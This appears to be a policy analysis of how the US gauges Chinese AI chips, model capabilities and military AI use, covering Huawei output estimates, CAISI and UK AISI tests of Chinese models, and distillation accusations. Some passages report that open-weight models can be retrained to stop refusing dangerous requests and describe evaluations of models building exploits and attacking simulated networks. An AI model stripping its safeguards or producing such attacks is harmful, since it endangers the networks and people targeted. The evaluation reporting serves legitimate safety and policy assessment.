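In September 2025, Bloomberg reported on Huawei's own plans in an article that Gulf News republished as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Huawei had told customers it could sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year, and was keeping about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state projects. For 2026 it planned 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a new four-die chip, which comes to 1.6 million dies. These figures included dies already in stock and depended on Huawei's own assumptions about yield.

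McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations that December, has two scenarios. The first assumed growth from the high end of public estimates for 2025, and the second doubled those figures. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had given 805,000 for that year and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. The scenario McGuire called aggressive, with 800,000 chips in 2025, was therefore close to the central estimate SemiAnalysis had already published.

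American officials reached a much higher figure that winter. They concluded that Huawei could make a few million 910Cs in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*.

| Source and date | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 (Bloomberg Law) | Up to 200,000 | – | – | Capacity to make Ascend chips |
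| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | – | Ascend chips of all types; for 2026, 910Cs with Chinese HBM |
| Huawei's plans, September 2025 (Gulf News) | About 300,000 910Cs; up to 1 million dies | 700,000 chips; 1.6 million dies | – | Planned output, including dies in stock |
| McGuire, December 2025 | 400,000 or 800,000 | 1 or 2 million | 2 or 4 million | Scenarios for finished chips |
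| US officials, December 2025 (Tom's Hardware) | – | A few million | – | 910Cs that Huawei could make |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – | Finished chips, including those with stockpiled or smuggled parts |

### Which disagreements are real

The estimates from SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg's sources differ partly because the first counts chips and the second counts dies. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put Huawei's 2025 production at 805,000 chips, including 653,000 910Cs, more than twice as many as Huawei had told customers to expect. Each 910C contains two dies, so if the rest were single-die 910Bs, the total is 1.46 million dies, compared with Bloomberg's figure of up to 1 million. That leaves a difference of nearly half a million dies, so the two sources also disagree about how much Huawei was producing.

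The gap for 2026 looks even larger, with 250,000 to 300,000 chips from SemiAnalysis and 1.5 million from Epoch AI. But Epoch AI's total includes only 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, so the two nearly agree about what China's memory makers could support. The other chips in Epoch AI's total are:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with slower memory that isn't HBM
- 430,000 910Cs, which the remaining stockpile of foreign HBM makes possible
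- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled HBM

Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei then designed a chip around it for the stage of inference that needs the least memory bandwidth. Patel and colleagues had also expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million stacks, assumes that 80 per cent went to Huawei, and subtracts what Huawei's earlier chips used. This leaves enough for 280,000 910Cs, and using smuggled memory in 2025 would have saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

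Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because half of Epoch AI's total comes from a press report of Huawei's plans for the 950PR, and the Journal's report may be based on the same plans.

Timing can matter as much as yield. A factory that grows steadily from 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month averages 35,000 over the year, and wafers started in the autumn don't become finished chips until the following year. Epoch AI treated SemiAnalysis's forecasts of CXMT's capacity as year-end rates and allowed five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Those two assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output with Chinese HBM by three-quarters.

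Revenue provides a way to check production estimates without relying on wafer counts. Arámburo, writing for Reuters, summarised a Financial Times report that Huawei's AI chips brought in $7.5 billion in 2025. If Huawei sold only 200,000 chips that year, the average price was $37,500, almost as much as Nvidia's far faster B300. If it sold 800,000, the average was about $9,400, less than half the price Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. The number sold may therefore be in between, though Huawei also keeps some chips for itself and the older 910B may have been much cheaper.

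Most of these disagreements matter less when chips are converted into total performance. Epoch AI measures output in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed. Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 are worth 880,000 H100-equivalents, while the 5.9 million chips Epoch AI expects from Nvidia are worth 23 million. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4 per cent as much computing power. In McGuire's higher scenario, this share is 5 per cent in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. In his lower scenario, it falls to 1 per cent by 2027. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to reach about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

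These percentages also depend on what the analyst measures. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2028 output with Chinese HBM at 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth, which often matters more for running a model than for training it. Peak speed can also overstate how well Huawei's chips perform. McGuire notes that the 910C has 80 per cent of the H200's processing performance on paper. But DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, found that in practice it delivered about 60 per cent of the performance of an H100, which differs from the H200 mainly in memory.

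### Foreign chips in Chinese hands

Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips that they have bought legally, obtained from smugglers or rented abroad. To estimate legal sales, outsiders start with Nvidia's accounts. CSIS cites $17 billion in revenue from Chinese customers in the financial year that ended in January 2025, and reports that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024. But revenue is an imprecise measure of how many AI chips China has, because it includes other products and because a company can be billed in one country for chips it uses in another. Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue by billing address but only 2 per cent by shipping address, a gap that could reflect such billing rather than smuggling.

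Estimates of smuggling often start from known cases, which give only a minimum. Journalists at The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks in 2024, and each network had evidence of deals worth more than $100 million, according to CSIS. Some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines to fool inspectors. By September 2026 smugglers were still getting Nvidia's best chips into China, but in modest quantities, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

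Outsiders may learn little from a developer's disclosures about how many chips it has. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had sold legally in China. Two thousand chips could have completed the run in 58 days, or 10,000 chips in under 12. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of that generation, including 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek would have had good reason to hide any H100s in China, because selling them there was illegal.

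Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad don't appear in Chinese import figures. Patel and colleagues say that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained its Seed models on an American company's cloud in the United States, and that it can rent Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from Oracle and Google. So an estimate of the chips inside China will understate how many chips Chinese companies can use. But the United States could cut off rented computing at short notice, which it can't do with chips already in a Chinese data centre.

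Huawei's Eric Xu said in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though the company acknowledged that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect. Even if Xu was right, the Nvidia chips China has accumulated could still provide more computing power than its Ascends. The Straits Times reported that leading Chinese developers still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones mostly to run the trained models.

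### How the estimates shaped the H200 decision

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China. The chip has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip Nvidia could previously sell there. Officials had considered options from banning all AI chip exports to China to allowing enough to overwhelm Huawei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). A person familiar with the discussions said Trump saw less risk in the sales because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance.

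One such system was Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 910Cs. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted a press report that White House officials had found it as good as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips. According to the same report, the decision took account of the forecast of a few million 910Cs in 2026.

The officials' calculation isn't public, but CSIS's inputs can produce a similar number. If SMIC used 50,000 wafers a month only for Ascend dies, with a 20 per cent yield, Huawei could finish 3.6 million 910Cs a year, but it would need 38 million stacks of HBM, about three times China's stockpile of foreign HBM. Patel and colleagues also calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory. A few million is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many chips SMIC's factories might support,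 but a poor forecast of how many Huawei would finish, because it leaves out the limit on memory.

The case for selling H200s doesn't depend on that forecast. Huawei's output and revenue are growing quickly, and it is looking for customers in Malaysia and Egypt. Every Chinese developer that has to use Ascend chips also helps Huawei find and fix faults in its software, one of its main weaknesses. H200 sales could keep those developers on Nvidia's software and take revenue from Huawei, while the United States still withholds the faster Blackwell chips. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, backed the sales as a way to bring American competition into Huawei's home market.

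McGuire argues against the sales on the grounds that China can't make enough chips for Huawei to be a serious competitor. A single CloudMatrix may match a single Nvidia system, but even in the higher scenario Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 of them by 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia systems. McGuire calculated that exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. That export figure was probably too high, since IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule BIS issued in January would permit up to a million.

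Exporting even a million H200s could matter a great deal, depending on how many chips Huawei makes. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so a million of them would more than double the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. If Huawei could make 3 million 910Cs, as the officials forecast, each with 80 per cent of an H200's processing power, the same exports would add only about 40 per cent.

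The two sides also disagree about whether H200s would replace Ascends or add to them. For now, H200s would probably add to the supply, because Huawei can't meet demand. It recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent, citing tight supplies of components, and DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of them, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Patel and colleagues also argue that China's push for self-sufficiency began before the export controls and will continue whatever the United States sells. American chips could take more sales from Huawei once China makes enough memory, and they could slow the improvement of Huawei's software before then.

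China's response complicated both arguments. Within days of the announcement, Sacks said China was rejecting the H200 in favour of its own chips, as Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reported. McGuire had interpreted China's earlier refusal of the H20 as a bargaining tactic. H200s eventually began shipping to China, which officials first confirmed at a House hearing on 14 July 2026, according to Legis1.

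McGuire expected no Huawei chip to surpass the H200 until the Ascend 960 in the last quarter of 2027. In September 2026, Huawei said it would launch one version, the 960DT, earlier, in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If the 960DT arrives on time and performs as promised, Huawei will surpass the H200 about nine months earlier than McGuire expected, though it would still need enough memory to make the chip in large numbers.

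## How does a government learn how good foreign AI models are and how they work?

Chinese developers reveal much more about their models than Huawei does about its chips. They publish technical papers, let anyone download the weights of many of their best models, and sell online access to other models. A government can usually test for itself how good these models are. It is harder to learn how the developers made them, how much that cost, and what they have not released.

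### Papers and the people who write them

A paper can supply numbers that no test of the finished model would reveal. The number of operations in a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters (individual weights) that the model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model gave 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

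6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If the run took the 2.788 million H800 hours that DeepSeek claimed, each chip averaged about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. That is 33 per cent of the H800's peak speed at 16-bit precision, or 17 per cent at the 8-bit precision DeepSeek used for much of the work. Both are achievable, so the claim is plausible, but this calculation doesn't prove it because DeepSeek supplied both the token count and the hours.

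The same paper shows how little a published cost may cover. DeepSeek's much-quoted $5.6 million is the number of chip hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and it excludes earlier research and trial runs. Developers also rarely describe their failed experiments, though a competitor could save months by knowing about them. DeepSeek's paper on R1, the model that surprised Washington in January 2025, was unusual in describing two approaches that hadn't worked.

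Papers also list their authors, which lets outsiders follow researchers from one employer to another and guess from their earlier work what a company is trying to build. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on whether governments could still restrain AI development, points out that few people can meaningfully advance the most capable models. A government might therefore struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. But researchers also stop publishing when their company keeps its methods private, so a gap in someone's publications is weak evidence of secret government work.

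### What the weights reveal

Engineers can read an open-weight model's architecture from its files and count its parameters. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), has 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). It is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Testers can run an open-weight model as often as they like without the developer knowing what they asked. They can also retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, then see what it does.

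The developer keeps the training data and recipe private, and they can matter a great deal. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced that August, has the same design as GLM-5.2 but went through more post-training. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026). An analyst who looked only at the architecture would have found no difference. Comparing the weights would show that they had changed, but not which training examples or rewards caused the change.

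If a developer withholds the weights, testers have to send questions through its website or programming interface. They can still measure the quality, speed and price of the answers. But the developer can see the questions, add filters, or replace the model without telling anyone.

### How CAISI tests Chinese models

In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which found them behind American models in performance, cost and security. That November, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot, the most capable Chinese model at its release. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). Cost was no longer a clear weakness, since V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model, on five of seven benchmarks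 (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the method most clearly. Staff downloaded the weights and ran the model on CAISI's own cloud servers. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set the model up correctly. Then they gave it science and mathematics exams, as well as tasks in which it worked as an agent, writing and running code over many steps.

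The longer tasks CAISI used include ExploitBench and PortBench. In ExploitBench, the model receives a version of the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and must turn that flaw into the most powerful attack it can. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, the model rewrites a program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works.

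| Test (score in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attack code) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

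The last three columns are American models, two from Anthropic (Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview) and one from OpenAI. GLM-5.2 nearly matches them on the exams but is far behind on the longer tasks. One reason is that almost every strong model now gets nearly all the exam questions right, so their scores can't differ much. Another may be that developers can train on published questions, deliberately or not, but not on PortBench. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

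CAISI combines the results with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On the scale CAISI uses for its charts, 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. As a rough illustration, if every question in a test were equally hard, the PortBench scores would put Mythos Preview 300 points ahead of GLM-5.2, and the GPQA scores would put it only 36 points ahead.

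GLM-5.2 was found to be similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older than GLM-5.2.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. The testers ran only selected cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, but it never ran arbitrary code, the most serious kind of attack. The best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on an undefended company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.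 It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

Kimi K3's overall cyber score has a wider margin of error than other models' because it depends on ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on that benchmark in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24 per cent in the joint report two weeks later, so a difference of two or three points between evaluations may come from how the testers ran them.

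### How many months behind?

Other testers also express the gap as a lag in months. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has a separate version for cyber tasks. Barry used the cyber version to assess GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* separates short cyber tasks from long ones. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) compares Moonshot's newest model with an American one on another index.

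| Tester or source | Models | Estimated lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | Overall ability |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | Overall ability |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | Cyber ability |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months; about 7 months | Short cyber tasks; long cyber tasks |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Cyber ability |
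| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average since January 2026 | Overall ability |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average since 2023 (range 4–14) | Overall ability |
| EconoTimes, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Progress Index |

Headlines have varied as much as the estimates. In Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a finding by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), from the same outlet, warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months.

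Part of the spread comes from how analysts convert scores into months. Developers release models at irregular intervals, so there is often no American model with the same score as the Chinese one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to estimate the lag anyway. Suppose the best American model scored 100 in January, the next scored 120 in July, and a Chinese model scored 110 in October. The lag is nine months if an analyst compares the Chinese model with the American model that scored just below it, and three months if the comparison is with the one just above. scaling01 prefers the third method, which is to draw a straight line through the American scores. The line reaches 110 in April, which gives a lag of six months.

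Epoch AI's figures show the same effect. It found that open-weight models were four months behind on average and 8 points lower on its index. It also found that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Both figures can be right because American scores rise in jumps. If a Chinese model matches the best American model of four months ago, and an American company has just released one that scores 8 points higher, the lag is four months but the difference in ability equals nearly seven months of average progress.

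The measured gap also depends on the test. UK AISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 differ by three months even though both concern hacking. Old tests tend to shrink the gap as the leading models approach full marks, and new tests that only the best models can do at all tend to widen it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that, for this reason, no single set of benchmarks can measure the gap over several years.

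Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret, because a small one may mean only that the test was easy for both countries' models. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's annual AI Index. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gives about 3 per cent. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 1.6 per cent lower than Mythos Preview on GPQA but 48 per cent lower on PortBench.

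Most of the 2026 estimates for general ability are between four and eight months. A government deciding how soon it must protect its networks would do better to look at the long cyber tasks, because they resemble a real attack more closely than short tasks or exams do.

### Models that outsiders can't test well

All these estimates compare models that outsiders have been able to use. If American companies held new models for five months before release and Chinese companies held theirs for one, the gap between released models would understate the real American lead by four months. If Chinese companies held theirs for longer than American ones, the gap would overstate it. CAISI knows something about unreleased American models, since it tested, with some safeguards switched off, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. It has no such arrangement with Chinese companies.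 Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested the model's security. Outsiders knew about this delay only because Z.ai announced it.

Some Chinese companies do not release the weights of their best models. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 and claimed that it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Bloomberg reported, but it did not release the weights. A foreign government can send Qwen4-Max questions, but it can't count the model's parameters or remove its filters, as it can with Kimi K3.1 Pro. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, publishes a list of CAISI's assessments. The Chinese models on it come from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which had all released the weights or promised to. If the developer of China's strongest model has not released its weights,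 CAISI's estimates overstate the American lead.

Poor testing can also make a model look weaker than it is. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended. Without it, GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. Agents' scores depend even more on the software around them and on how many tokens they may use. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on one popular software test tend to be lower than other testers', probably for these reasons.

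Developers have the opposite incentive. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai ran the model on ExploitBench inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and counted a capability if the model achieved it in any of three revisions. If a model has an even chance of success on each of three independent attempts, this method raises its score from 50 to 87.5 per cent. Such a score shows what a persistent attacker might achieve, but it isn't comparable with an average over single attempts.

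Evaluations also go out of date quickly. CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 five weeks before Z.ai announced a successor with far stronger cyber skills.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3 to 60

How long a gap lasts depends partly on how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years, a developer would need a ninth of the original computing power at the slowest rate and 1/3,600 of it at the fastest.

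The estimates measure different things. One of Barnett's sources, a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, looked mainly at how well models predict text. It found that the computing needed for a given result had halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold improvement a year. That measure captures better architectures and pre-training but misses most of the gains from post-training, which can greatly improve a model's reasoning and its work as an agent without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The estimate of 60, from a 2025 analysis by Scher, includes these gains because it uses scores on recent tests of ability.

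Scher also measured how fast other developers catch up after someone reaches a new level. Catching up is usually easier than getting there first, because the later developers know that it is possible and can often copy the method. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If a company uses 10²⁴ operations to distill a small model from one that took 10²⁶ to train, an analyst who counts only the small model's training will record a hundredfold gain in efficiency. The company did save that much computation, but only because the larger model already existed.

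Tuning a small model to do well on particular benchmarks also makes progress look faster than it is. The data are sparse because many developers no longer disclose how much computing they used, and a few wrong guesses can change the result substantially.

The faster, catch-up rate is usually the relevant one for a government comparing itself with a rival. Suppose the rival has a quarter of the leader's computing power and can use every new method at once. It would need about 15 months to match what the leader can do today if progress were threefold a year, but only about four months if it were sixtyfold. A rival can therefore be just a few months behind despite a large shortage of chips, so officials can't infer from the small gap that export controls have failed to limit China's computing power.

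Barnett proposes an international limit on the computing power used to train AI models. The faster algorithms improve, the sooner governments would have to lower the limit and monitor smaller groups of chips.

### What distillation reveals

Unlike most governments, American developers can learn about Chinese models from records of who has used the developers' own models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Usage records can include network addresses, payment details and the questions asked. Before a rival releases a new model, the questions may reveal which skill it is trying to improve. The records don't show which answers the rival used in training, or how much those answers helped.

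Evidence from a finished model is weaker. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios' request for comment. Two models can also resemble each other for an innocent reason, because models train on web pages and the web is full of text written by AI. DeepSeek offered this defence in the version of its R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025. It said it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it collected contained many of them.

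Analysts disagree about how much distillation explains foreign models' performance. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it may be why Kimi K3 got poor results on attack code. If American companies' filters blocked requests for such code, Moonshot would have had few good answers to learn from.

*Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that GLM 5.1, which Z.ai allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, beat Opus 4.6 in a private test of finding and exploiting real security flaws. One of the flaws it found let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. Z.ai had never seen the test, so it couldn't have trained on it, and copying alone doesn't usually make a model better than the one it copies. If Z.ai did distill Opus, it must have added something of its own.

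### The House committees' report

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models in the American economy. Over seven months the committees had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They had also consulted American AI developers and received classified briefings.

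The committees found that American businesses, from start-ups to some of the largest companies, widely use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. They also found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance. Much of this use is hard to trace, since a company can download a model once, modify and rename it, and build it into products whose buyers never learn where it came from. A government can therefore test a Chinese model thoroughly and still not know which of the country's banks or hospitals depend on it.

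The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models through distillation, and that American firms are helping to supply training data for Chinese models. The chairmen's foreword cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries. An annex covers Zhipu's links to the Chinese military.

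The report is a political document as well as an investigation. The chairmen use its findings to argue for American alternatives to Chinese models and for penalties on distillation. They write of "stolen intelligence" and compare Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress paid billions of dollars to remove from American networks. Some of their evidence is in a classified annex that the public can't check, and the American developers they consulted compete with the accused Chinese companies. The accounts and intermediaries are good evidence that distillation happened, but it is much harder to tell how much of China's progress depends on it. Cases such as GLM 5.1 suggest that it depends on distillation less than the chairmen imply.

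The foreword also warns that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cyber security. It relies on an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), gives a matching account. But Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag would put GLM-5.3 level with the best American models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. The two assessments may differ because Anthropic assessed the ability to build a complete attack, while Epoch AI averaged results across many cyber tasks. CAISI's own, narrower finding, published on 17 September, was that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

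## How does a government learn which algorithms a foreign military uses?

Anyone can download GLM-5.3, including any army, so CAISI's tests show what the Chinese armed forces could use, but not which models they actually use. Before a model is useful in war, engineers have to connect it to sensors or databases, install it on a network that may have no internet connection, and find out how it fails. Officers then have to trust it enough to change how they make decisions. A country can be ahead in models but well behind in putting them to military use.

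Each kind of evidence usually covers only one step in adopting a system. A purchase request shows that a unit wanted the system, and a contract shows that a supplier agreed to provide it. Routine use is the hardest step to establish because it leaves few public documents and a military has good reason to hide it.

### Counting the army's purchases

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes some of its purchase documents so that companies new to military work can bid. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has done much of the public research on these documents. An early CSET study covered equipment contracts from 2020. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers contract awards, and *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers requests for bids.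 Datenna, a data company, produced another count in *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025).

| Study | Period | AI-related documents | Source of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2020 | 343 contracts | More than 66,000 records from army units and state defence companies |
| Datenna | 2020 to 2025 | 1,617 tenders | More than 850,000 PLA records |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2023–2024 | 2,857 awards | Public PLA award notices |
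| Probasco and colleagues | 2023–2024 | More than 9,000 requests | Public PLA requests for bids |

Datenna found far fewer documents over a longer period because it searched for two Chinese words meaning "smart" or "intelligent". The two later CSET studies combined keywords with sorting by a language model, and counted anything that supports AI or autonomous technology, including data systems, virtual reality and robots. The number of "AI purchases" therefore depends heavily on what researchers count as AI.

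Awards are stronger evidence than requests, since they name a supplier and usually a price. McFaul and colleagues used language models to extract the winner, the bidders and the value from each notice, and checked a sample by hand. They also looked up the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Most of the biggest winners, such as the state electronics group CETC (90 contracts) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (92), had worked with the military for decades. But 243 of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those were founded after 2010.

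The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, which is small beside the several hundred billion dollars China spends on its military each year. The total excludes classified contracts, which probably include the most sensitive systems. The number of awards made between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20 per cent, though the study reports 16 per cent.

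Requests give more detail about the technology. Probasco and colleagues used a language model to translate them and read a large subset themselves, referring back to the original Chinese. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once over more than 200 miles. Others wanted algorithms to identify and track objects in the ocean from sonar data. A few requests named a technique. One was for a system that would coordinate autonomous vehicles and support deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Another was for detecting radio signals using weak supervision, which trains a model on imprecise labels.

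The budgets were mostly small and the deadlines were often only three to six months away, so many of these projects were probably prototypes. None was for a major weapons system. The requests don't show which projects worked. Other researchers can't easily check the findings, because the documents are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withheld references to them.

The PLA may not publish every award, and some award records for early 2023 are missing, so the two CSET collections don't reliably show that about a third of the requests led to a contract. WireScreen, a company that analyses Chinese business records, found Nvidia's A100 chip in 177 military procurement records, although the United States banned its sale to China in October 2022. It also found failed tenders and supplier shortages, so units don't always get what they ask for.

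### Requests that name a model

Some notices specify a commercial language model, which brings an analyst much closer to identifying the algorithm. In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* described dozens of PLA documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters reported in BusinessWorld that it had seen a dozen such tenders that year and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It couldn't verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen.

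The PLA has since shown interest in more developers. In a May 2026 notice, it sought comments on a project to run models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax on an internal network without internet access. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) took that notice and several others from the House committees' joint report.

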